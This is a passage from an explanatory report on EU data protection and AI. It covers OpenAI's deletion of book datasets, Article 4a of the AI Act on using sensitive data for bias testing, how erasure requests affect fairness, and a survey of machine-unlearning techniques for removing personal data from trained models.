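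In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". That would be a good reason under the GDPR, because Article 17(1)(a) requires controllers to erase personal data they no longer need. The authors suing OpenAI suspect that it deleted the books because it knew it had no right to them. The reason could affect damages, since American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

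OpenAI made its account of the deletion harder to believe by changing it. In June 2025 it tried to withdraw the statement about non-use, then said that the confidentiality of legal advice covered all its reasons. In November Wang ruled that OpenAI had lost that protection and had to disclose its communications with its lawyers about the deletion. Stein set her ruling aside in February 2026, finding that the words "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice and that OpenAI had not relied on its lawyers' advice to defend itself. He accepted OpenAI's undertaking not to argue at trial that it had believed in good faith that its conduct was legal.

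OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. According to the publishers' motion, the authors plan to file a separate one over the destruction of the books data. Whether OpenAI broke a duty to preserve the files will depend largely on whether it already expected a lawsuit in mid-2022.

A company in OpenAI's position in 2022 would face legal risk either way, because keeping a pirated library may itself be an infringement and deleting it may look like destroying evidence. It could have given one copy to its lawyers and recorded when and why it deleted the rest. A deletion schedule adopted before any dispute would also help, since the company could then explain the deletion to a court without relying on what its lawyers said at the time.

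In September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026), an American writers' organisation, and its co-plaintiffs asked Stein to rule without a trial that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed their copyrights by pirating the books and copying them for training. He could rule for them without learning why OpenAI deleted the datasets, because liability for copying does not depend on intent.

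## Using sensitive data to test for bias

A company testing for bias may first have to collect data that the GDPR normally forbids it to hold, whereas a company preserving evidence for a lawsuit already has the data. Sex and age are not among the GDPR's special categories, so the software firm can follow the ordinary rules when it compares how its applicant-ranking tool treats men and women. It needs an exception to use health data, which is a special category.

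The tool can be unfair even without sensitive data. It may have no record that an applicant had cancer but still rank her lower for an eighteen-month gap in her employment history. Without health data, the firm could see that gaps lower the ranking, but not whether this mostly hurts people who have been ill.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose the firm takes applicants whom human recruiters judged suitable and counts how often the tool wrongly rejects them. It has 400 applicants who never had cancer and 100 who did. Each group is only a sample, so the measured error rate will differ from the true one by chance. The typical size of that difference is the standard error:

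standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an error rate p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the error rate is 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 points, for the group of 400, and 4 points for the group of 100. The standard error of the gap between the two groups is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points. By the usual convention of two standard errors, the firm would have to measure a gap of about 9 points before it could rule out chance. A tool that wrongly rejects 25% of cancer survivors and 20% of everyone else could easily pass the test.

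Each erasure from a small group makes the test less precise. If 50 people leave the group of 400, the standard error rises from 2 points to 2.1. If 50 leave the group of 100, it rises from 4 points to 5.7. A single erasure from the group of 100 has little effect, raising the standard error only to 4.02 points.

Erasures can also distort the result, because the people who ask for them are not a random sample. At a 20% error rate, the tool wrongly rejected 20 of the 100 cancer survivors, and those 20 have the most reason to be angry with the firm. If ten of them have their data erased, the measured error rate falls to 10 in 90, or 11%, and the tool looks fairer than it is. A larger sample would not correct this if rejected applicants had their data erased at the same rate.

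### What Article 4a allows

A paragraph in Article 10 of the AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to address bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI replaced that paragraph with Article 4a. The new article's first paragraph, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in full, still lets these providers "exceptionally" process sensitive data, as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Six conditions apply in addition to the GDPR's rules.

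| Condition | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job | Try invented CVs first and show where they fall short |
| (b) Limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Replace names with codes and keep the health data out of other products |
| (c) Strict control and documentation of access | Let only authorised employees open the file, under a duty of confidentiality, and log each access |
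| (d) No transfer to other parties and no access for them | Keep the file in-house |
| (e) Deletion once the firm has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set an end date and be ready to delete earlier |
| (f) Written reasons in the GDPR record of processing | Explain why the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not do |

Condition (a) is harder to meet than it looks, because the firm could do part of the test with invented data. It could write pairs of CVs that are identical except for an eighteen-month gap and compare their rankings. This would show whether the tool reacts to gaps without using anyone's health data, but not how often real cancer survivors have such gaps or what else in their applications the tool marks down. To answer those questions, the firm probably needs data about real people. It cannot avoid Article 4a by guessing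 who belongs to which group, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data indirectly revealing someone's sexual orientation are themselves sensitive.

Paragraph 2, which is new, extends the permission to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, and to deployers of high-risk systems. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as the recruitment agency that bought the ranking tool. The same six conditions apply, and the processing must also be strictly necessary to deal with possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The paragraph mentions in particular systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. The ranking tool could become one if the firm trained its next version on the applicants whom the agency hired from the current rankings.

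Paragraph 2 expressly creates no duty to test for bias. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may therefore use health data to check whether the chatbot treats cancer patients worse than other people, but it does not have to.

### Retesting, auditors and records

A bias gap that the firm closed in 2028 may reopen in 2029, because the firm will update the tool and the agency will receive different kinds of applicants. Condition (e) treats the correction as a single event, so by then the firm will have deleted the health data and must collect a new sample. If one applicant in twenty has had cancer, the firm needs 2,000 applicants to find 100 survivors, and 10,000 if only a fifth agree to answer a question about their health.

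It is also unclear what the firm should do when the first test finds no bias, since it then has nothing to correct. Condition (e), as worded, lets it keep the data until the retention period ends, but the requirement of strict necessity suggests that it should delete them once the test is finished. A firm that plans several rounds of testing would do better to record this from the start and set a retention period that covers them.

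If the firm trains on the health data to correct the bias, deleting the file afterwards does not remove the data's influence on the model's weights. Whether those weights contain anyone's data depends on what the model memorised, which the firm would have to test separately.

A customer or campaign group might reasonably trust an independent test more than the firm's own, but condition (d) bars the firm from giving an outside auditor access to the data. The auditor can write the test, have the firm run it and receive only the totals, though it must then rely on the firm to say who belongs to which group. The firm might argue that an auditor working on its instructions is a processor and so not an "other party". The GDPR's term "third party" does exclude processors, but Article 4a uses different words and does not define them.

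The same condition prevents the firm from getting data from its best source, the agency, which knows the applicants but may not send the firm a list of them with their illnesses. The agency can run the test itself under paragraph 2 and pass on the totals. However, Article 4a does not oblige it to, and an agency that finds a problem usually cannot repair the model.

Under condition (f), the firm keeps its reasons for using the health data but not the data itself. The firm must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so in 2035 a regulator could learn that it had tested the tool and why it needed health data, but could not repeat the test. The firm can keep the totals for each group, the test program and the version of the model. Totals such as "20 errors among 100 people" are normally anonymous. A row that covers only one or two people may not be, so very small groups have the weakest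 records as well as the least precise tests.

### An erasure request from someone in the test

Suppose the nurse applied for a job through the agency, is one of the 100 cancer survivors in the test, and asks the firm to erase her data. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations can allow the firm to keep the data only when the law requires the firm to test. That duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the ranking tool, so the exception does not apply before then. It never applies to testing under paragraph 2, because that paragraph creates no obligation.

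Even after December 2027, the firm must show that keeping her data is necessary. Removing one person out of 100 changes the standard error by 0.02 points, so the firm could hardly claim that it needs her record. The same is true of each of the others, but if everyone asked for erasure, the firm could not run the test. The GDPR also makes an exception for statistical purposes where erasure would make them impossible or seriously impair them, and a firm might argue that a bias test is statistical work. This argument would be stronger against many requests from a small group than against one.

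The firm can avoid most of these disputes by running the test soon after it collects the data and then deleting the individual records, so that it holds only totals by the time an erasure request arrives.

### The dispute over the wider permission

In its proposal (available on IPEX, the EU parliaments' document exchange), the Commission presented the change as a way to make it easier for companies that want to correct bias to comply with data protection law. The GDPR already allowed companies outside the high-risk class to use sensitive data with explicit consent, so it goes too far to argue that they could not lawfully test at all without the change. But consent is a poor basis for a bias test, because people who agree may differ from people who refuse, and job applicants may feel unable to refuse, which makes their consent invalid.

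On 20 January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the proposal, supporting the extension with limits. They acknowledged the risks of undetected bias (Reed Smith, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU digital omnibus on AI*). They wanted to keep the standard of strict necessity and to define the permitted cases clearly (National Law Review, *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation*, 2026). They would also have confined the permission to cases where the risk of harm from bias is "sufficiently serious" (Mondaq).

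The final law follows much of this advice. Paragraph 2 requires strict necessity and lists the kinds of harm that count. It sets no separate threshold for how serious the harm must be, so a company may use health data to look for any bias likely to have even a slight negative impact on fundamental rights.

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of the digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and other civil society groups, opposes the new permission as a "worrying derogation". The groups fear that it will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. They consider pseudonymisation insufficient because advanced AI tools can re-identify people from supposedly protected datasets. They also say that regulators will find it harder to notice misuse of the data in systems outside the high-risk class, because these systems escape most of the AI Act's requirements.

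The oversight gap seems the most serious of these objections. Data protection authorities can still inspect such a company, but they would first need a reason to suspect it. The fear that sensitive data will spread from company to company is less convincing, since condition (d) forbids that. Also, if the whole law had been rejected, as the groups wanted, the developer of an ordinary chatbot would have had to rely mainly on consent to use the data needed to test whether the chatbot treats ill people worse.

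### What American lenders may ask

American law has dealt with the same problem in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, religion, sex and other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about these characteristics, on the theory that a lender who does not know an applicant's race cannot discriminate on that basis. As of 2025, the rule had two important exceptions.

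The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American mortgage lenders to ask applicants their race, ethnicity and sex and report the answers to the authorities, which lets researchers compare refusal rates between groups. No such data exist for car loans and credit cards, so regulators have estimated race from surnames and home addresses, a method that misclassifies many people.

Any lender may also ask applicants for sensitive data to test itself, if they are free not to answer. If the lender then corrects any problems it finds, the test results are privileged, so regulators and opponents in court generally cannot obtain them. Article 4a contains no such protection. A European company that tests voluntarily and finds a bias has created evidence against itself, so many companies may prefer not to use paragraph 2.

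In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed ending lenders' liability for rules that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Self-tests mostly look for this kind of disparity, so the change would give lenders less reason to run them.

### Sensitive data that developers collect by accident

Article 4a covers data that a company deliberately gathers to test for bias. It does not excuse a developer whose crawler picked up the sentence about the nurse's cancer. For that situation, the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping rely on *GC and Others*, the search engine judgment, and limit the relief to "incidental and residual" collection. The developer must prove that it meets the conditions and regularly check that its precautions work.

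Those precautions start before the crawl, when the developer should set precise collection criteria, filter out sensitive data and exclude types of site that are bound to contain it. If someone later writes in with a plausible indication that a text is sensitive, the developer must delete it from its datasets, even without proof.

These precautions can make bias worse. A filter that drops every page about cancer treatment removes patient forums as well as private details, so the model learns less about people who have been ill. To test for this, the developer needs people whose medical history it knows. Because the filter has removed that information from the crawl, the developer would have to recruit them separately under Article 4a.

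In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding the rule on accidental collection to the GDPR, as a new exception for sensitive data that remain in AI datasets or models despite the developer's efforts. The developer would have to take measures against collecting such data and remove what it finds. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could keep the data but would have to prevent them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. The EDPB's draft makes no such allowance for datasets.

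EDRi objects to this exception for the same reason it objects to Article 4a. The EDPB and EDPS gave a separate opinion on the wider package in February 2026, and SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports serious concerns about the package's changes to the GDPR. The exception is not yet law, and its wording may change when Parliament and the member states negotiate the package in 2027. For now, developers have only the EDPB's cautious reading of *GC and Others*.

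### When one group deletes more than others

Erasure can also make the model itself less fair. De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to request erasure. To test the effect of such uneven requests, they trained image classifiers on three public datasets, deleted half of one group's pictures and retrained the classifiers on the rest. They then measured accuracy on new pictures of the same group.

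| Dataset and task | Group that lost half its pictures | Original accuracy | After retraining | After retraining with extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, guessing age | African Americans aged 20 to 29 | 71.2% | 58.7% | 69.6% |
| CelebA, recognising blond hair | Blond men | 40.6% | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| Waterbirds, recognising bird type | Waterbirds pictured on land | 56.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

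The loss of accuracy comes from the missing data rather than from an imperfect shortcut to retraining, because the researchers retrained the models without the deleted data, the remedy that the CNIL considers most effective. Accuracy over the whole FairFace test set fell by only 0.7 points, so a firm that checked only this figure would have noticed almost nothing. Accuracy fell most for small groups. When the researchers deleted 90% of the blond men, who had made up 0.8% of CelebA, accuracy on that group fell by about 20 points. Accuracy on women without blond hair was only mildly affected, although their share of the data fell from 44% to 7%.

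The last column of the table shows a simple repair. The training program picks the remaining pictures of the depleted group more often, about twice as often if half have gone, so that the group keeps its original share of the training. This worked well on FairFace and CelebA. It did little for Waterbirds, where the researchers suspect that the model overfitted the few pictures left. The developer must also know which group every remaining picture belongs to. If the groups are ethnic, this again requires sensitive data, this time about people who did not ask for their pictures to be deleted.

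Earlier work suggests that uneven deletion requests are the main problem. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) compared two unlearning methods with retraining on three datasets and found that deleting data uniformly does not necessarily affect fairness.

Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, moved the experiment to models that answer questions about pictures. They generated 4,000 fictitious people with 40,000 portraits and balanced their attributes, so that men, for example, were no more likely than women to hold right-wing views. They trained two open models on half of these people, then removed half the data about right-wing men. To measure bias, they asked the models about faces the models had never seen and compared the answers across groups. An unbiased model would show no gap between groups.

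In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap rose from 4.25 points to 30.42 after retraining without the deleted men. In Idefics3-8B, it rose from 7.08 to 22.00. Once half of the right-wing men had been removed, most of the men left in the data held other views, so the models learned a link between sex and politics that the full dataset did not contain.

The researchers also tried nine approximate unlearning methods on Qwen. All of them left a smaller gap than retraining did, but most also removed less. The retrained model still answered 17% of the questions about the deleted men correctly, presumably by guessing. The researchers' own method, designed to be fair, cut the gap to 0.18 points, but the model still answered 35% correctly. Only two methods removed about as much as retraining. One needed everyone's group labels and left a gap of 13.62 points, and the other also made the model stop answering most questions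 about the people it was meant to remember.

These experiments exaggerate the effect developers should expect, since half of any group is unlikely to ask for erasure at once. A general-purpose model trained on much of the web would hardly change if one nurse's data were removed. The ranking tool is more sensitive to erasure, because the firm fine-tuned it on a recruiter's past applications, which may include only a few dozen from cancer survivors.

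In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna and Dauda (2026) made CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, forget young women as a category. The model's performance shifted to older women, so the bias moved mainly along gender rather than age. Erasure requests don't involve deleting a whole group, but a developer might try it to stop a model from classifying people by a sensitive trait.

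Unlearning can also reduce bias if the developer chooses what to remove. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports an improvement of up to 97% in the gap between men and women when a model judges whether a face is smiling, with little loss of accuracy. Developers don't have that choice with erasure requests, because the data they must remove depends on who asks.

People with unusual data may also get less out of their own deletion requests. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B on court cases and on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. They then applied unlearning methods to 1% of the training data and used membership inference to measure how much trace of it remained compared with a model retrained without it. In a second run, they changed only the phone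 numbers' area codes in the emails to be forgotten, replacing each with the rarest code in the collection, which appeared once, while Houston's appeared 135,307 times.

The trace was at least 20% stronger for the rare data in most combinations of method, attack, dataset and model. With one method on GPT-2, the area code alone raised the leakage score from 0.093 to 0.144. The exceptions were mainly on Llama-2, where some methods overshot and altered the model's response to common data more than to rare data. "Minority" in this study means any uncommon data, so the result does not show that ethnic minorities fare worse as such. It does suggest that testing on randomly chosen deletions will overstate how well unlearning works for people whose details are rare.

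## How data is removed from a trained model

A developer that must remove the nurse's profile from a trained model can choose among about ten techniques. The strongest is to retrain the model without the profile, and the weakest is to leave the model unchanged and check its answers. The techniques differ in cost, what they guarantee, and how much data the developer must still have when the request arrives.

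### What counts as removal

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the text in random order, so two runs on the same data give two different models. Researchers therefore compare training procedures by the models each might produce and how likely each model is. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) counts an item as unlearned when training on it and then removing it gives exactly the same distribution of models as never training on it, a standard known as exact unlearning.

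Approximate unlearning tolerates a small difference. In the usual definition, which *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) adopts, a procedure succeeds if, for every collection S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The retrained model is one that the developer trained without the forget set. S can be any group of models, for example all those that correctly complete the journalist's sentence about the nurse's cancer. Epsilon (ε) limits how many times likelier the unlearned model is to fall into that group, and delta (δ) is a small allowance on top. Both are zero in exact unlearning.

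If one retrained model in 100 would complete the sentence by luck, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, at most about 1.1 unlearned models in 100 may do so. With ε = 5, e^ε is 148 and the limit rises above 100%, so the guarantee has no effect here. The bound holds for every S, so it holds for every test anyone could run on the model.

A procedure that always returned the same useless model would satisfy this definition. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) therefore also requires the procedure to leave a model almost unchanged when it is asked to remove nothing.

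The definition also describes a procedure, so nobody can tell whether a model meets it by examining one set of weights. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that training on different datasets can produce the same weights. They treat the training program itself as the evidence of exact unlearning, provided the developer ran it correctly.

### Training again without the data

Retraining from scratch means repeating the whole training run on the dataset without the forget set, which produces a model with ε and δ at zero. It takes as much computation as the original run. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model, with 7 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens. This took 512 Nvidia H100 chips three days, or about 37,000 chip-hours. Computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so a model like Llama 3.1 70B, with ten times the weights and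 fifteen times the text, would need around 150 times as much. The developer would then have to repeat its fine-tuning and safety tests on the new model.

A developer can shorten retraining by restarting partway through the original run. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a training program that saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and logs the items used at each step, along with the random seeds and step sizes. When a removal request arrives, the program loads the last checkpoint from before the item first appeared and replays the log with a blank in the item's place. On Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, this removed a random 5% of the items and produced a model bit-for-bit identical to one from a separate run that followed the same log without them.

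How much computation the replay saves depends on when the deleted item appears in training. If each page appears once, a single page appears halfway through on average, so the replay skips half the work. If 50 scattered pages must be removed, the earliest appears about 2% of the way in on average, so the replay repeats nearly everything. The developer must also have set up the log before training. The log keeps the identifiers of deleted items, so if the identifier is a web address containing the nurse's name, her name stays in the log after her page is deleted.

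Shrishak's March 2024 report for the EDPB, *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, describes a related shortcut in which the developer stores the weight changes that each batch of data caused and subtracts them on request. The stored changes for one batch can take up as much space as the model itself. The result is approximate because every later change depended on the earlier ones.

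### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a method that trains several models so that each item influences only one of them. The developer divides the dataset at random into shards and trains one model on each, with no exchange between the models. To answer a question, the system queries every model and takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities. When an erasure request arrives, the developer deletes the item from its shard and retrains only the model trained on that shard.

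With 20 shards, one deletion request means retraining 5% of the parts. If 50 requests are spread at random, the chance that none falls in a given shard is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so on average about 92% of the parts need retraining.

| Requests handled together | Average share of 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 60 | 95% |

Handling the 50 requests one at a time is worse. Each requires 5% of the computation of a full training run, so together they require two and a half times as much as retraining everything once. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard, or about 60 requests in this case.

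Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The developer divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves a copy of the model before adding each one, so retraining can start from the last copy that predates the item. For a single request, this makes retraining up to 1.5 times faster on average, and much faster if the item is in one of the last slices. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the developer stores about 1,000 copies.

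In tests, that arrangement made unlearning 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 requests on shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two points in both cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model was trained on too few pictures of each category.

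Starting each shard's model from one the developer has already trained on public data recovers most of the lost accuracy. In a test with 10 shards, the loss on one measure of accuracy shrank to under one point. The software firm could use this approach for its ranking tool, sharding only the recruiter's past applications, and could then remove an applicant exactly and with little computation. It could not remove the nurse's newspaper profile this way, because the model the firm started from was trained on it.

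A developer that can predict who will request erasure can put those people's data in a few small shards and retrain only the models trained on those shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this may harm fairness, because people a model treats badly have more reason to request erasure.

For a large language model, 20 shards would mean 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, and all of them would have to run to answer every question. *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026) notes that more shards reduce the computation needed for each deletion but leave more models to train and maintain. Some later methods shard only small add-on modules, called adapters.

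*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that sharding is exact only if people's deletion requests do not depend on the published model. That condition often fails. If the nurse requests deletion because a chatbot revealed her illness, her request depends on how the data was randomly divided, so the models that remain after many such requests are no longer a random draw. The paper obtains a guarantee for such cases by choosing the contents of each shard independently of the others.

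### Models built from removable parts

FlexOlmo, a 2025 system by Shi and colleagues, assigns each data source its own part of the model. It uses a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer has several modules and a router chooses which ones process each token. The developer first trains a public model on general web text and gives a copy to every data owner. Each owner trains one new module on its own data, keeping the public weights fixed, and sends back only the module. The developer then joins the modules and builds the router from one row of numbers per module.

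To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its module and its row in the router, without any retraining. None of the remaining weights were trained on that data. Shi and colleagues tried this with seven sources, including news, Reddit posts and computer code. Without the news module, the model wrote worse news articles, but its results on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

A version that kept four sources apart averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 51.5 for a comparable model trained on all the data together with twice the computation. Generating answers also takes more computation when the sources are kept apart, because several modules run for each token.

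The design works well for a newspaper that wants to withdraw an archive it licensed, but less well for the nurse, whose profile is one page among millions in the news module. To remove only that page, the module's owner would have to retrain the module on the rest of its data. In this experiment, that is 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the text used to train the public model. If the hospital also posted the profile on its staff page, that copy was probably used to train the public model, which can't be removed.

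*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the removable parts much smaller. It attaches a memory to an image model, with one entry per person summarising the features of that person's pictures. On request, the developer deletes the entry and briefly readjusts the model, using one picture of the person and the retained data. This was up to 54.8 times faster than retraining. But the pictures also shaped the main model's weights, and the researchers claim no formal guarantee of removal.

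### Limiting each item's influence

Differential privacy limits each item's effect on the model during training, before anyone asks for erasure. The training program caps the weight change that each item would cause at a fixed size, then adds random noise to the total. The result satisfies the same inequality as approximate unlearning, but here the inequality compares a model trained with the item to one trained without it. On one view, the developer can then answer an erasure request by deleting the item from its dataset and leaving the model unchanged.

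Bourtoule and colleagues reject that view because a small influence remains. Only ε = 0 would remove it, and a model trained that way could not learn anything. The protection also weakens as requests add up. In the simplest form of the guarantee, where δ is zero, ε grows in proportion to the number of items removed. A model with ε = 0.1 for one page has ε = 5 for 50 pages, and at that level the bound in the earlier example no longer limited anything. The protection weakens in the same way if one person appears on 50 pages.

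Shrishak suggests combining differential privacy with a model retirement policy. The developer deletes personal data from the dataset as requests come in and trains a new model after enough requests. The noise added for differential privacy reduces accuracy, which is one reason developers do not use it everywhere. Shi and colleagues make differential privacy optional in FlexOlmo and recommend it to owners of private data.

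Certified removal gives a similar guarantee after training. At the end of training, the forget set and the retain set pull the weights in opposite directions with equal force. Without the forget set, the weights would drift to a new resting point, which one step can estimate:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ × g + noise

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, or how fast that loss changes as each weight moves. H is the curvature of the loss on the retain set, which indicates how far the weights must move before that loss stops falling. The noise hides the error in the estimate. The method works for models such as linear regression, but Bourtoule and colleagues considered it unsuitable for complex ones. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so any practical version has to approximate it.

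### Partly reversing the training

Most methods for language models come without a guarantee. They give the model a short extra round of training that works partly in reverse. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of these methods, write the basic loss as a sum of two terms:

unlearning loss = −(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

The training program lowers this total. Because of the minus sign, it does so by raising the model's error on the nurse's profile, while the second term keeps the error low on everything else. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The developer supplies the model, the profile and a sample of the retain set, and gets back the same model with slightly different weights. This takes very little computation compared with a full training run, since the program processes only a little text. In a common variant, the second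 term penalises changes from the original model's next-word probabilities.

The weakness is that the first term has no upper limit. The loss on a word is 4.6 if the model gives it a 1% chance and 13.8 if the chance is one in a million, so the program can always gain by lowering the chance further. Without a strong second term, this can ruin the model's general ability.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the first term with one that fades out:

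loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p / p₀)^β)

In this formula, p is the probability the changed model gives the forget text, p₀ is the probability the original model gives it, and β is a setting. As p approaches zero, so does the loss. With β = 1, the push starts at the same strength as in the basic method, then falls to 18% of that when p is a tenth of p₀ and to 2% when p is a hundredth of p₀. Because the formula includes p₀, the developer needs the original model's probabilities for the text being removed.

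Other preference methods train the model to favour a refusal such as "I don't know" over the old answer. SimNPO drops p₀ and adjusts for text length. RMU changes the values in a layer inside the model, pushing those that the forget set produces towards a random pattern and keeping those for the retain set close to their original values.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the balance between the terms matters as much as the formula. In the original NPO tests, increasing the weight on the retain set at first improved both forgetting and the model's general ability, but past a certain point it weakened forgetting. Ren and colleagues also cite growing evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it.

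### Distilling into a fresh model

Distillation is meant to leave behind any information that unlearning suppressed but did not remove. The developer first applies one of the gradient methods, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to give the same next-word probabilities as the unlearned model on a large body of ordinary text. The new model inherits no weights, so information about the nurse can reach it only through those probabilities. If the text never mentions her, little should get through.

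That argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how much information could still pass from the unlearned model to the new one. The new model can also learn about her directly if the text contains another copy of the profile. Distillation costs much more than the gradient round alone because it is a separate training run in which the unlearned model must also process every passage. The developer saves part of that cost if it was already going to distil the model into a smaller one for its customers.

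### Unlearning without the retain set

The gradient methods need only a sample of the retain set, but even that may be unavailable. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) says developers often cannot obtain the whole set because of storage, privacy and access constraints. As a substitute, it combines texts on subjects close to the forget set with general text from Wikipedia.

The choice of substitute affects what the model loses. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the retain set in effect defines the forget set, because the method has no other information about what to keep. If the substitute contains nothing about the nurse's hospital, the model may lose facts about the hospital along with her illness.

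*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no retain set. It runs the forget text through the original model and ranks the words by probability. Names, dates and unusual facts rank lowest, and grammar and stock phrases rank highest. For each of the lowest-ranked words, the method sets the target probability of the memorised word to zero and rescales the probabilities of the other possible words. For the rest of the text, it keeps the original probabilities as the target. It then trains the model towards these targets, so the ordinary words in the nurse's profile serve as the retain set. On four standard benchmarks, the method balanced forgetting and general ability better than rivals that used retained data.

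Another method, O³, also needs no retained data. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter for each removal request, along with a detector that switches the adapter on when a question seems to concern the forgotten material. Xu and colleagues note that the method depends on the detector working and adds computation to every answer.

In October 2026 Radić and colleagues proved that unlearning from the model and the forget set alone is not always possible. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a model stores only the lowest test score among accepted applicants. In one dataset the accepted applicants scored 50, 60 and 90, and in another 50, 85 and 90, so both models store 50. If the applicant who scored 50 asks for erasure, retraining would give 60 in the first case and 85 in the second. The stored 50 and the erasure request are not enough to determine which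 is right.

They also calculated that, to support up to 100 deletions, this type of model must store on the order of 100 times as much information about the dataset as ordinary training keeps. Memorising more training data to make deletion possible also makes a model more likely to count as personal data under the EDPB's test. The proofs cover simple models, and the researchers leave open whether large language models already memorise enough to be an exception.

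The proof doesn't apply to methods with guarantees because they use information from elsewhere. In *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) estimate the curvature H of the missing data. Radić and colleagues mention other methods that use a substitute dataset.

Sometimes the forget set is missing too. A developer that has already deleted the nurse's profile from its files has nothing to feed into a gradient method. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with guessing what the missing data contained. If the guess leaves out something the model memorised, the leak continues, and if it includes something the model never learned, unlearning damages the model needlessly. The paper's method instead extracts what the model has memorised and uses that text as the forget set. It is simpler for a developer to run the unlearning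 before deleting the file.

### Deletion outside the weights

Many chatbots look up documents in a retrieval database and add them to the user's question before the model answers. If the nurse's profile is in that database, the developer can delete it in seconds without any further training of the model. Xu and colleagues warn that one document leaves many traces: passages cut from it, the numerical codes that make them searchable, stored answers, summaries, and the memory of any AI agent that read it. The developer needs to know where all of these are to delete them. If it later rebuilds the search index from an old copy, the profile comes back.

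Even complete deletion from the database does not change the model's weights. A developer that expects many deletion requests can therefore keep personal data out of training and use them only through retrieval, where they are easy to remove.

Output filters also leave the weights unchanged. Some compare each draft answer with a stored copy of the forbidden text and block words that match. Others add an instruction to the user's question that tells the model to keep a subject confidential. Filters are cheap and take effect at once. However, the developer has to store the text or subject being hidden, unless the filter uses general rules, as the CNIL prefers.

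Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, combine a filter with an unlearned model. The original model drafts an answer, and the system calculates how much likelier that draft is under the original than under the unlearned one:

gap = average over the words of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft, bans its distinctive words and has the original model write another. If an unlearning method leaves too small a gap, the unlearned model is first trained until the gap on the forget set is about 6, meaning it assigns each word a probability roughly 400 times lower than the original model does. The developer can then show a regulator a large gap for the nurse's data and almost none for other people's. However, the original model, which may still retain information about her, stays in service as long as the chatbot does.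 If her erasure request covers the weights, it also covers the original model's weights.

### What the developer has to keep

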